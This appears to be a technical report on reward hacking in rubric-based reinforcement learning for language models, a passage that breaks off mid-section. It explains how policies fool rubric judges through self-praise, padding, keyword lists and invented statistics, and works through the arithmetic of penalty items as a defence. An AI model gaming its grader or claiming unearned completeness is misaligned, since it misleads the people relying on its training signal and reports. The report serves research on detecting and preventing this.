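# Adding exploit-detecting criteria and penalties to rubrics during training

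## What a rubric reward is and how a model exploits it

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a method for training language models on tasks such as medical advice and scientific explanation, where a program can't check the answers as it can for code or arithmetic. Developers write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a second language model scores answers against it. Those scores are the reward used in training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the method as increasingly the default recipe for open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that technical reports on large production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, mention rubric-like criteria, though often with only partial documentation.

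A model can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it may learn to announce that its answer is complete or to fill the answer with words from the rubric. Developers who notice such a trick commonly add a rubric criterion that penalizes it, then resume training.

### From criteria to a reward

In education, a rubric is a marking scheme. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a marker can check separately. In rubrics used as rewards, each criterion, or item, is typically a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Every item has a weight, the number of points it is worth. An item with a negative weight is a penalty item, and an answer loses points if the item is true of it. Wang, Shi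 and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, reproduce a typical example from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A user asks how to fix the posture behind a sore neck. An answer earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and 6 for advice to text less. It loses 5 if it does not recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness.

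The model in training is the policy, and the model that marks its answers is the judge. In the experiments reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives only the user's question. The judge receives the question, the answer and all the rubric items in a single request, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each item. A program adds up the weights and scales the total using one of several formulas, which create somewhat different incentives.

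Suppose a runner asks what to do about a knee that hurts during runs, and a developer writes a four-item rubric for the question. One answer is honest but incomplete: "Halve your distance for two weeks and stop if the pain turns sharp. Do step-ups and straight-leg raises three times a week." Another answer contains no advice: "This answer gives a complete plan for your knee. It explains how to cut back your running, sets out the best strengthening exercises and lists every warning sign that calls for a doctor."

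| Item | Weight | Honest answer | Exploiting answer, lenient judge | Exploiting answer, careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises running less until the pain eases | +4 | true | true | false |
| Names a strengthening exercise | +3 | true | true | false |
| Names a warning sign that calls for a doctor | +3 | false | true | false |
| Tells the runner to push through sharp pain | −4 | false | false | false |
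| Reward (points divided by the 10 available) | | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Training then uses the reward to update the policy. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers, called rollouts, to the same question and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the others. Mahmoud and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per question. Suppose the runner's question yields only four: two honest answers at 0.7, a thinner one at 0.4, and the exploiting answer, which the lenient judge marks at 1.0. The average is 0.7, so GRPO makes the exploiting answer more likely, makes the thin one less likely, and doesn't push the honest ones in either direction. This happens even though the policy never sees the rubric. One exploiting rollout in the group is enough, and the next group will probably contain more like it.

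### Four common exploits

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the answers must get worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the stricter definition, in which the reward rises while the true objective falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality falls or stays the same. The looser definition is more practical, because training is wasted even if the policy merely stops improving. Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they substitute a reference judge, a stronger model or panel of stronger models that checks the training judge and plays no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the two judges to identify policies that satisfy the training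 judge without writing better responses.

Self-praise is the exploit in the runner example. A typical line is "This response is accurate, complete and meets every requirement." The judge has to decide whether the answer covers a point, and it gives credit because the answer contains a sentence to that effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues found an almost pure case on a physics question that asked for a derivation. The policy's answer described a derivation, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." It scored 1.000. A second policy, which had a different kind of preliminary training before reinforcement learning, wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. In preliminary training, the first policy had learned to copy answers from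 a teacher model that could see the rubric and had instructions to maximise the score. The team suggests that claims of compliance entered the policy's answers at this stage and that the judge's mistakes later reinforced them.

Padding is text that adds no substance, such as "It is also worth remembering that the knee is a complex joint and that many runners face similar questions." Such a sentence seldom earns a point alone. But a longer answer is more likely to touch on what a rubric item asks for, and a judge has no basis for deducting points for length if no item covers it. In one medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the average answer grow from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers to a given question also tended to satisfy more items, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the growth came from the rubric.

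A model can exploit a rubric by listing relevant keywords without explaining them, as in "Key points: load management, quadriceps strengthening, red flags, physiotherapy." The judge marks the topic as covered because the answer contains the right vocabulary. Simple word-counting rules are even easier to satisfy this way. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a request for a company description that uses "innovation" at least three times, which a model can meet by writing the word three times in a row. The paper presents rubrics as the solution, since an item on coherence would catch the repetition, but they only partly solve the problem. When Wang, Shi and colleagues reran their experiment without telling the teacher to maximise the score, the policy produced outlines of answers that earned credit for content they did not provide.

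An unsupported assertion is a claim about the subject made without evidence, such as "Recent trials show that step-ups resolve this kind of knee pain in nine runners out of ten." If a rubric item asks the answer to give a reason for the exercise it recommends, this sentence has the right form, and a judge without access to the trials may accept it. This exploit is probably the hardest of the four for a judge to catch, because a false statistic reads much like a true one, while self-praise can be recognised from its wording. Mahmoud and colleagues report that answers contained more factual claims, and more incorrect ones, as training went on.

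### Judge error and rubric silence

An answer can receive an undeserved high reward because the judge misapplied a rubric item or because no item covers the answer's flaw. The distinction matters when adding items, since a new item affects the two problems quite differently.

To measure judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues took rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and gave the same answers and items to three stronger models. They counted a credit as wrong only when all three rejected it. Across four training runs, they found 53,447 wrong credits of three types. In 36.0%, the item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge read something into the answer that it didn't say, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The most common single error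 was crediting an item with two requirements when the answer met only one, even though the judge's instructions said to return true only if every part was met.

These errors also tend to be generous. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper of the two training judges, disagreed with the panel's majority on about a quarter of its verdicts, wrongly crediting an item in 19.8% of cases and wrongly refusing credit in 4.4%. Training amplifies the generous mistakes because GRPO reinforces the rollouts that benefit from them, whereas a strict mistake only lowers the reward of a good answer. A judge whose errors look tolerable on ordinary text can therefore become much less reliable after a policy has trained against it for several hundred steps.

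A model can exploit what a rubric leaves out even when the grader makes no errors. An answer to the runner could name the exercises and the warning signs, run to 1,500 words and falsely claim that stretching rebuilds cartilage. The grader would score all four items in the table correctly and the reward would be 1.0, because the developer wrote no item about length or false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking the same strong judges to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. The judges mostly preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. The team attributes this to its rubrics, which gave nearly all their weight to the presence of content and very little to penalising faults, though it describes the evidence as correlational.

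Some cases fall between a judge's error and a gap in the rubric. *CARE* (2026) divides the faults of rubrics into incomplete coverage and flawed items with exploitable loopholes. The item "names a strengthening exercise" has a loophole, since the single word "squats" satisfies it. The rubric covers exercise and the judge is correct to credit the word, but the item requires too little.

If a rubric omits something or words an item loosely, the obvious remedy is to write the missing item or tighten the loose one. Adding items is less promising against judge error, because the judge that was fooled must also apply the new item. It may still work if the trick is easier to spot than the missing content is to verify. For example, deciding whether an answer praises itself takes less skill than checking a derivation in statistical mechanics. Wang, Shi and colleagues sent the flagged answers back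 to the same judge with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone, and the first policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently distinguish claims from actual content once the instruction mentioned the difference. The test used one dataset and changed the judge's instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about penalty items.

### Patching

In this report, patching means adding or rewording a rubric item after seeing an exploit. The team trains the policy for a while, then reads a sample of the highest-reward answers, because GRPO is already making answers like these more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues also search for a suspected shortcut among high-scoring outputs. The reader, who may be a person or another language model, looks for poor answers in the sample and tries to describe in general terms what they have in common. The team adds that description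 to the rubrics as an item, may check that it doesn't lower the scores of good answers, and resumes training until the next reading.

In the runner example, the reader would find the answer that promises a complete plan, identify the exploit as self-description in place of advice, and add a fifth rubric item, "Describes or praises itself instead of giving the content", with a weight of −5. The exploiting answer would then score 0.5 even with the lenient judge. The honest answers would still score 0.7, which would now be above the group's average, so training would make them more likely. A weight of −2 would be too small, because the exploiting answer would score 0.8 and still rank highest.

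A static rubric stays fixed throughout training, while an evolving rubric's items change during training. *CARE* calls updating the rubric as hacking emerges the natural remedy, by analogy with the older practice of collecting new human ratings to update a learned reward model, which it describes as costly and slow. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria as a next step, but did not include them in their own experiments. Shan and Shao say only that self-evolving systems may patch weaknesses as they are discovered. The reasoning behind patching is plausible, but whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

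How well patching works depends largely on whether it can keep up with the policy. A single run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 medical questions, 16 rollouts for each and five passes through the data, producing about a million answers, of which a person could read perhaps a few hundred. Exploits also appear at different times. When Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave a judge a bias towards certain words, the policy was exploiting it by step 116 of training on one dataset, but it did not exploit a bias towards self-praise until step 478, so an inspection at step 200 would have caught only the first. A policy penalised for saying "this answer is complete" may also switch to "a physiotherapist would recognise this as the full standard of care", which the new criterion may or may not cover.

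The other open question is whether the added items create new exploits. A fallible judge has to apply each one, and the policy trains against it like the rest. A penalty for self-praise might teach the policy to drop an honest closing remark that its plan covers the essentials. A penalty for unsupported assertions could make an invented citation score higher than a true sentence without one, which would be a worse fault than the one the penalty was meant to fix.

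## Theory: when a penalty makes an exploit unprofitable

A penalty item deters an exploit only if the policy loses more reward to the penalty than it gains from the exploit. Whether it does depends on the weights, how often the judge detects the exploit, and the formula that converts verdicts into a reward. The formulas below come from published papers. The worked examples and any conclusions without a named source are this report's own derivations, based on arithmetic rather than training runs.

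### Two scoring rules

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Their scoring formula, here called rule A, adds up the weights of the items the judge marks true, including the negative weights of penalty items, and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. The judge can also return 0.5 for a partly true item, so a partly present fault subtracts half the penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues define a different formula, here called rule B, which also adds points for each penalty the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights.

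- Rule A: (points earned − penalty points incurred) ÷ positive points available
- Rule B: (points earned + penalty points avoided) ÷ (positive points + penalty points)

For example, a rubric might have four positive items worth 5, 5, 3 and 3 points and one penalty item worth −4. Rule A divides by 16 and rule B by 20.

| Answer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0/16 = 0 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Meets a 5-point and a 3-point item, no fault | 8/16 = 0.50 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
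| Meets the same two items, judge flags the fault | 4/16 = 0.25 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Meets nothing, judge flags the fault | −4/16 = −0.25 | 0/20 = 0 |
| Meets everything, no fault | 16/16 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |

The 0.20 that rule B gives an empty answer makes no difference in ordinary GRPO training. For this rubric, a rule B score is always 0.8 times the rule A score, plus 0.2. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that answer, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*). Subtracting the average removes the 0.2 and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.8, so both rules yield the same advantages.

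The two rules do have different effects if a team adds other rewards to the rubric score, as Shao and colleagues do for format, search and citations. In this example, rule B shrinks the differences between answers by a fifth, which gives the other rewards more influence. The training curves also differ if the team adds the penalty item halfway through training. Under rule B, the score of the same clean answer with 8 points rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and someone watching the average reward could mistake this for progress. Under rule A, a new penalty can only lower the average or leave it unchanged.

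Every weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets was positive, so their experiments never used the part of rule B that handles penalties. The experiments are good evidence about judges and about rubrics without penalties, but they don't show how a policy responds to that part of the rule.

### The break-even condition

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points that a lenient judge awards for missing content. Suppose an answer misses one of the 3-point items but adds "This answer covers everything a specialist would raise", and the judge credits the item as a result. Under rule A, the self-praise is worth 3/16, or 0.1875.

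The same judge applies the penalty of 4/16. Let p be the chance that it flags an answer that praises itself, and f the chance that it flags a clean answer by mistake. Self-praise then adds (p − f) × 4/16 to the expected penalty. If p is 0.9 and f is 0.05, this is 0.2125, which exceeds the gain of 0.1875, so training pushes the policy away from self-praise. If the policy drifts towards sentences like "A specialist would find little to add here" and the judge flags only 60% of them, the added penalty falls to 0.1375 and self-praise again raises the reward, by 0.05 per answer.

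The divisor of 16 cancels out, which leaves a simple condition. A penalty deters an exploit when

(p − f) × penalty weight > undeserved points won.

Rule B gives the same condition. In the example, p has to stay above 0.80 to make the exploit unprofitable, so a phrasing that the judge catches three times in four is still profitable for the policy.

The obvious response to a falling p is to raise the penalty weight. The table gives the weight at which an exploit breaks even when f is 0.05.

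| Undeserved points | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one small item) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 8 (two items) | 9.4 | 14.5 | 32 |
| 16 (the whole rubric) | 18.8 | 29.1 | 64 |

The bottom row matters because some exploits earn nearly the full score. The physics answer that only described its derivation, for example, scored 1.000. To deter an exploit like that, a penalty would have to outweigh all the positive items combined, even if the judge caught nine cases in ten.

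A heavy penalty also makes the judge's false alarms more harmful. With a weight of 12, a clean answer that the judge flags by mistake loses 0.75, and in a group of 16 clean answers there is a 56% chance that the judge flags at least one. Training then pushes the policy away from a good answer. Random false alarms mostly slow learning, but if they are concentrated on one honest habit, the policy will learn to drop it.

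Published rubrics often set penalties well below these levels. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) allow weights of 1 to 5 for positive items and −1 or −2 for "pitfall" items. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.05, a 2-point penalty deters only exploits that win less than 1.7 points, which is at most one item of weight 1. These small penalties can be enough for pitfall items, which describe errors that people commonly make on the question. An ordinary error wins no undeserved points, so any penalty makes it unprofitable. The weights become too small when a team reuses them against an exploit that the judge is rewarding.

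The value of f deserves as much attention as p. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly marked items true in 4.8% of its verdicts and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. These are shares of all verdicts on items that ask for content, so they aren't direct estimates of f, and a judge's accuracy on content items may not carry over to penalty items. But if Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked penalty items true as often, f would be at least 0.37. Even if p were 1, the penalty would then reduce the exploit's advantage by only 0.157, less than the 0.1875 the exploit earns.

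### A published result on judge error

In statistics, p − f is called Youden's index, or J. It is the rate at which a test correctly returns "true" minus the rate at which it wrongly does so. Rad and colleagues studied GRPO with a checker that returns a single right-or-wrong verdict and can err in both directions. They derived that the gap in average advantage between good and bad answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Bad answers therefore disappear if J is positive, with noise only slowing this down, and become dominant if J is negative. They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code while adding artificial errors to the checker, and accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, reports the same relationship, in which the group average cancels the false-positive rate and J scales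 what is left.

A positive J isn't enough for a penalty item to make an exploit unprofitable, because the exploit also earns points on other items and the policy is trained on the weighted sum. In the example above, the self-praising answer gains more from an undeserved 3-point item than it loses from a penalty with a J of 0.55. The same penalty would favour the clean answer if it were the entire reward.

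J could even be negative for a penalty item if the judge confuses "this statement is true" with "this answer is good", because the judge would then reward the fault. The risk is greatest with items such as "Fails to mention a warning sign", where "true" means the answer has a fault. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewrites penalty items during training, and its prompt for the rewriting model states that "true" means the fault is present, however the item is worded.

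Rad and colleagues note that both error rates may drift as the policy and the checker change, so their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. This is the main weakness of any break-even calculation done at the time of a patch, because the team measures p on self-praise it has already seen, and training then favours self-praise with a lower p.

### Clipping and all-or-nothing rewards

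Rule A can produce negative scores, and some teams replace them with zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how rubric verdicts become rewards, presents this clipped form as standard. Clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it weakens penalties on answers that already score low, because a penalty can't take their scores below zero.

An answer that meets none of the four positive items scores 0 without self-praise. If it praises itself and wins the 3-point item, it scores 0.1875 when the judge misses the self-praise. When the judge catches it, the total is −0.0625, which is clipped to 0, so self-praise can raise this answer's score but never lower it. If the judge catches self-praise with probability p = 0.9, the average gain is about 0.019. Increasing the penalty weight can't make this gain negative, because the answer already scores 0 when caught. Without clipping,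 self-praise would lower the same answer's score by about 0.038 on average.

| Points the answer earns honestly | Average effect of self-praise, unclipped | Average effect of self-praise, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | +0.019 |
| 3 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| 8 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

A larger exploit is also profitable for better answers. If it adds 8 undeserved points and the judge misses it 40% of the time, it raises the expected score of any answer with 5 honest points or fewer, whatever the penalty weight. Such answers are common on hard questions and early in training, when the policy's behavior is still forming. Rule B avoids this problem because its scores already lie between 0 and 1 and an answer always loses the full penalty.

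An all-or-nothing reward, which pays 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, has a similar but more severe weakness. If a team adds the requirement "Does not praise itself", the size of the penalty no longer matters because failing any criterion reduces the reward to 0. This is a very strong deterrent for an answer that would otherwise have passed, since self-praise can't raise its reward and, with the same judge, lowers it by 0.85 on average.

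Now take an answer that lacks one required item and would score 0. Suppose self-praise persuades the judge to credit the missing item half the time, and the new requirement catches the self-praise nine times in ten. The answer then scores 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, down from 50% without the new requirement. Self-praise still raises the expected score, and will do so whenever the new requirement has any chance of missing it, because an answer that gets caught scores the same 0 it would have scored anyway.

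GRPO gives rare successes more weight than a 5% average suggests. If one answer in a group of 16 scores 1 and the others score 0, dividing by the small standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 3.9, against −0.26 for each of the rest. On a question that the policy can't answer honestly, a single undetected exploit therefore gets the largest advantage in the group.

### Compensation between criteria

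Under a weighted sum, an answer can offset a fault with points earned elsewhere, which is called compensation. With the example rubric, an answer that loses 4 points for self-praise can more than recover them by meeting two 3-point items it would otherwise have missed. Compensation doesn't by itself make the fault profitable, because the same answer without self-praise would still score higher. But it does let a faulty answer rank above a clean one in the same group, and GRPO then reinforces everything in the faulty answer, including the fault.

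*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the argument to missing content. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may score the same as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't reliably do, while the reminder is very easy to produce, so maximising the summed score doesn't favour the decision. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the optimiser will do. Its training experiments, which fall under remedies other than penalties, support the argument most clearly in medicine and dialogue.

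The paper's remedy is to let one fault void a whole group of criteria instead of deducting points for each fault. Before training, a model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds. A penalty item holds when the fault is absent. Each group description also ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is.

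In the running example, suppose a 5-point and a 3-point item form one group, and the other two items and the penalty form a second. The groups weigh 8 and 12. An answer that meets everything but praises itself scores 16/20 = 0.80 under rule B and 8/20 = 0.40 under the grouped reward, so self-praise now lowers the score by 0.60 instead of 0.20. The paper derives that the expected reward for meeting a criterion is proportional to the probability that all the others in its group are met, assuming independence. If the policy meets each of the two content items in the second group 90% of the time, the expected loss from self-praise is 0.49. If it meets each of them half the time, the expected loss is 0.15, less than under rule B, because the penalty has no effect when the group has already failed. Points still add up across groups, so an answer can make up for one failed group with another.

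*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula to limit compensation. It treats the rubric score as recall, the share of the required content that an answer covers, and also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. With equal weighting, an answer with full coverage and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, where a plain average would give it 0.60. Padding lowers this reward even if no rubric item mentions it, so a team can discourage kinds of padding it hasn't seen yet. But a judge has to decide which sentences are necessary, and Ryu and colleagues found that all the judges they considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models on that question.

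### Items on which every answer agrees

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If the judge gives the same verdict on an item for all 16 rollouts, the item adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's average reward removes it. This holds for a penalty of any weight, even when the verdict is correct. For example, if every answer in the group praises itself and the judge flags them all, the policy learns nothing about self-praise from that group.

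A penalty therefore works badly when it is added late. Suppose 99% of the policy's answers contain the exploit. About 85% of groups of 16 will then consist entirely of exploiting answers, and the new penalty has no effect in those groups. The equation that Rad and colleagues derive for a perfect checker implies that, all else equal, the share of bad answers shrinks about 127 times more slowly when it is 99% than when it is 50%. Their model idealises training as smooth, average behaviour, but the direction is clear enough to favour early and frequent inspection. They also show that if the policy never produces a good answer to a question, training can't create one, so a penalty can only shift the policy towards clean answers it already sometimes produces.

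All-or-nothing scoring makes uniform groups more common because it collapses many verdicts into one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a run that combined all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail score. In about two thirds of the groups, all eight answers to the question received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

Shao and colleagues use this property to keep an evolving rubric short. After scoring each group, they delete the items with zero variance and keep those with the highest standard deviation. This saves judge time, and an item that scores every answer the same contributes nothing at that moment. But a penalty that has eliminated an exploit from the group also has zero variance, so the procedure deletes it. If the exploit returns, the language model that writes new items during training has to detect it again. Ranking by standard deviation also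 can't distinguish real differences between answers from inconsistent judging, so a vague penalty that the judge applies at random will rank above a precise one that the policy rarely triggers. Shao and colleagues keep the rubric items written before training throughout the run, but the penalties for hacking are mostly among the items added and deleted during training.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* takes the opposite approach to a penalty that has stopped separating answers. Its prompt instructs a model to keep the weight and broaden the wording, so that the item catches subtler, implicit or partial versions of the same fault. Broader wording should raise p, but it can easily raise f as well. In the running example, if a rewrite raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 and f from 0.05 to 0.20, p − f is 0.70. The net penalty is then 0.175, less than the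 0.1875 that self-praise gains, so the exploit is still profitable. A team that checks only whether the new wording catches the rephrased exploit would miss this.

### Is a complete patch possible?

The calculations so far concern one exploit at a time. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a substitute reward is safe to optimise at all. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A tie doesn't count as an opposite order, so a simplified reward that ignores some distinctions could in principle be unhackable.

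Their main theorem rules this out in most cases. If two rewards are unhackable over a set of policies that includes an open set (roughly, a policy and all small variations on it), then either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Training on one question with a fixed rubric and a length limit fits these assumptions if the whole answer counts as a single action.

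The result follows because a policy's expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities. Suppose a question has three possible answers with true quality 1, 0.5 and 0, and a rubric scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. The rubric ranks the answers perfectly. But a policy that always gives the middle answer has a quality of 0.5 and a reward of 0.8, while a policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst otherwise has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.6. The second policy has higher quality but lower reward, so the pair of measures is hackable. To avoid this, the rubric would have to score the middle answer at exactly 0.5.

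Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the reward are considered, or only those that are nearly deterministic. In an Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that it also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. Non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies, but Skalse explains in the summary that this is because a very slight change to a reward can barely affect how it ranks a finite set, and doubts that the result is of much practical use.

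In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Suppose the owner patches the reward by adding the bedroom. If the robot must follow one fixed plan, the reward is now unhackable, even though it still omits the kitchen. But if the robot can act at random, as a language model does, the reward is still hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen on nine days in ten, and only the kitchen on the tenth, earns 0.9 on average, although the owner would much prefer the second robot.

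The theorem implies that no set of penalties added to a rubric can guarantee that a higher reward never means a worse policy, unless the rubric score matches true quality up to a change of scale. The same limit applies to each version of an evolving rubric.

Patching can still be worthwhile under the theorem, which concerns whether a reversed pair of policies exists and doesn't address whether training will ever move from one to the other. In the three-answer example, the policy with the highest reward is also the best policy, so an optimiser that reached it would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later work should weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. By that measure, a patch is valuable if it removes a reversal that the policy is about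 to find. The theorem also doesn't address speed, so it can't settle whether a team finds exploits faster than the policy does.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. They also conclude that developers should use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy separately before release. The same advice applies to a patched rubric, because passing every item, including the penalties, is evidence only about the faults that the rubric's writers anticipated.

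## Reports from training teams that added criteria by hand

In 2025, teams at Meta, Moonshot AI (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) and Ant Group described rubric items they had written to stop reward hacking. The models and tasks differed, but every team wrote an item against self-praise in answers. Each team published the wording of its items and enough detail about its reward to work out how the items affect the policy, but much less about whether they worked.

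### Two questions added to every rubric

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow requests with many conditions, such as one for a child's party invitation in the voice of a dragon, with the details in a bulleted list and only five exclamation points. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on rubrics written by human experts, wrote a rubric for each training prompt, and another fine-tuned copy judged the responses. A response earned the reward only if it met every criterion in its rubric.

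Early in the experiments, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards. He and colleagues then added the same two criteria to every rubric in the training data. One requires the response to be clean, defined as "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other requires it to be complete, with a last sentence that "is not cut off".

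The cut-off criterion makes sense because a policy that keeps checking and rewriting its answer will eventually reach the length limit, which ends the text mid-sentence. But an answer padded to just below the limit still passes. The self-evaluation criterion can also miss a single line of self-praise, which isn't "very verbose" and fails only if the judge reads "weird artifacts" broadly enough to include it.

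A "yes" to either question counts in the answer's favour, as with the other items in He and colleagues' example rubric. This wording keeps the judge from confusing "the fault is present" with "the answer passes". Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a "no" to either question loses the whole reward, so the questions deter self-praise only in answers that would otherwise pass.

The two criteria would be much weaker if the reward were the fraction of criteria met. In a rubric with eight original items and the two additions, each item would be worth 0.1. If self-praise earned an answer one undeserved item, the answer would gain 0.1, and it would lose 0.1 if the judge failed it on self-evaluation. A judge that always caught the self-praise would only cancel the gain, and one that sometimes missed it would leave the exploit with a net gain on average.

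He and colleagues compared these rewards, but they measured benchmark scores, not reward hacking. Each score is the percentage of answers in the team's own benchmark that meet every criterion. Their hybrid reward is the average of the all-or-nothing and fractional rewards.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Average as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
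| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The hybrid row gives an average of 55.7, which mistakenly repeats the score for complex instructions. Its three scores average 52.8, so the hybrid reward falls slightly below the fractional one, which contradicts the team's description of it as the intermediate case. The all-or-nothing reward still has the highest average, by 4.5 points. But the benchmark also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours that reward, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report how often the policy praised itself under each reward.

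### What the Meta ablation shows

He and colleagues state that the two criteria "fully address this issue" in their experiments. They trained the policy without the criteria and found that it tended to add artifacts or write overlong answers. This is the only ablation of added criteria in the three reports, and it is qualitative.

The published example is a kindergarten teacher's request for a few jokes about the numbers up to 10, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The model trained with the criteria writes five jokes and stops. The model trained without them follows most jokes with a note on the requirements the joke meets, then claims that about half the jokes discuss fruit and vegetables, although four of the five mention one or the other. It revises one joke and prints the whole set twice more, and the text breaks off as it starts again. The model trained with the criteria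 follows the fruit and vegetable instruction no better, since all five of its jokes mention them.

A single pair of answers can't show how large the effect is. Suppose the criteria did nothing and both models praised themselves on 30% of prompts, independently of each other. On 21% of prompts, the model trained with the criteria would still avoid self-praise while the other model praised itself, so a team with a few hundred test prompts could find dozens of such pairs. He and colleagues describe a general tendency, not only this one case, which makes a real effect likely. But they give no rate of self-praise for either model and no benchmark score for the run without the criteria. The rise in the average from 51.4 to 58.1 is the effect of the whole training method.

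The judge had also improved. He and colleagues measured its agreement with human verdicts by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement. The original Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515. Fine-tuning on expert verdicts raised this to 0.656, and then reinforcement learning raised it to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. The team credits the better judge with reducing reward hacking as well.

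The evidence for this is again one example, the dragon invitation. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a tidy invitation, while the policy trained with the original judge appended a count of its exclamation points and repeatedly rewrote the invitation. If that second run also used the two added criteria, as the description of the method implies, they did not prevent self-evaluation when the judge was weak. The better judge removed the visible exploit, but the tidy invitation still contains ten exclamation points when the user allowed five, an error that a simple program could catch.

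The judge's accuracy also determines how much harm the vetoes do. If it wrongly failed a good answer on each of the two added criteria 5% of the time, about one good answer in ten would lose its whole reward. He and colleagues report the judge's agreement over all criteria but not for these two, so its detection and false alarm rates on them are unknown.

### Prohibitions in a pairwise ranking

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters. The team took separate measures for instruction following and for open-ended questions.

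For instruction following, programs check conditions such as length, and a language model judges the rest. An additional "hack-check layer" detects answers in which the model falsely claims to have followed the instructions. The team doesn't publish the layer's wording or explain how a detection changes the reward. It introduces the layer as a precaution against "potential adversarial behaviors", so it isn't clear whether the team had seen the exploit or only expected it.

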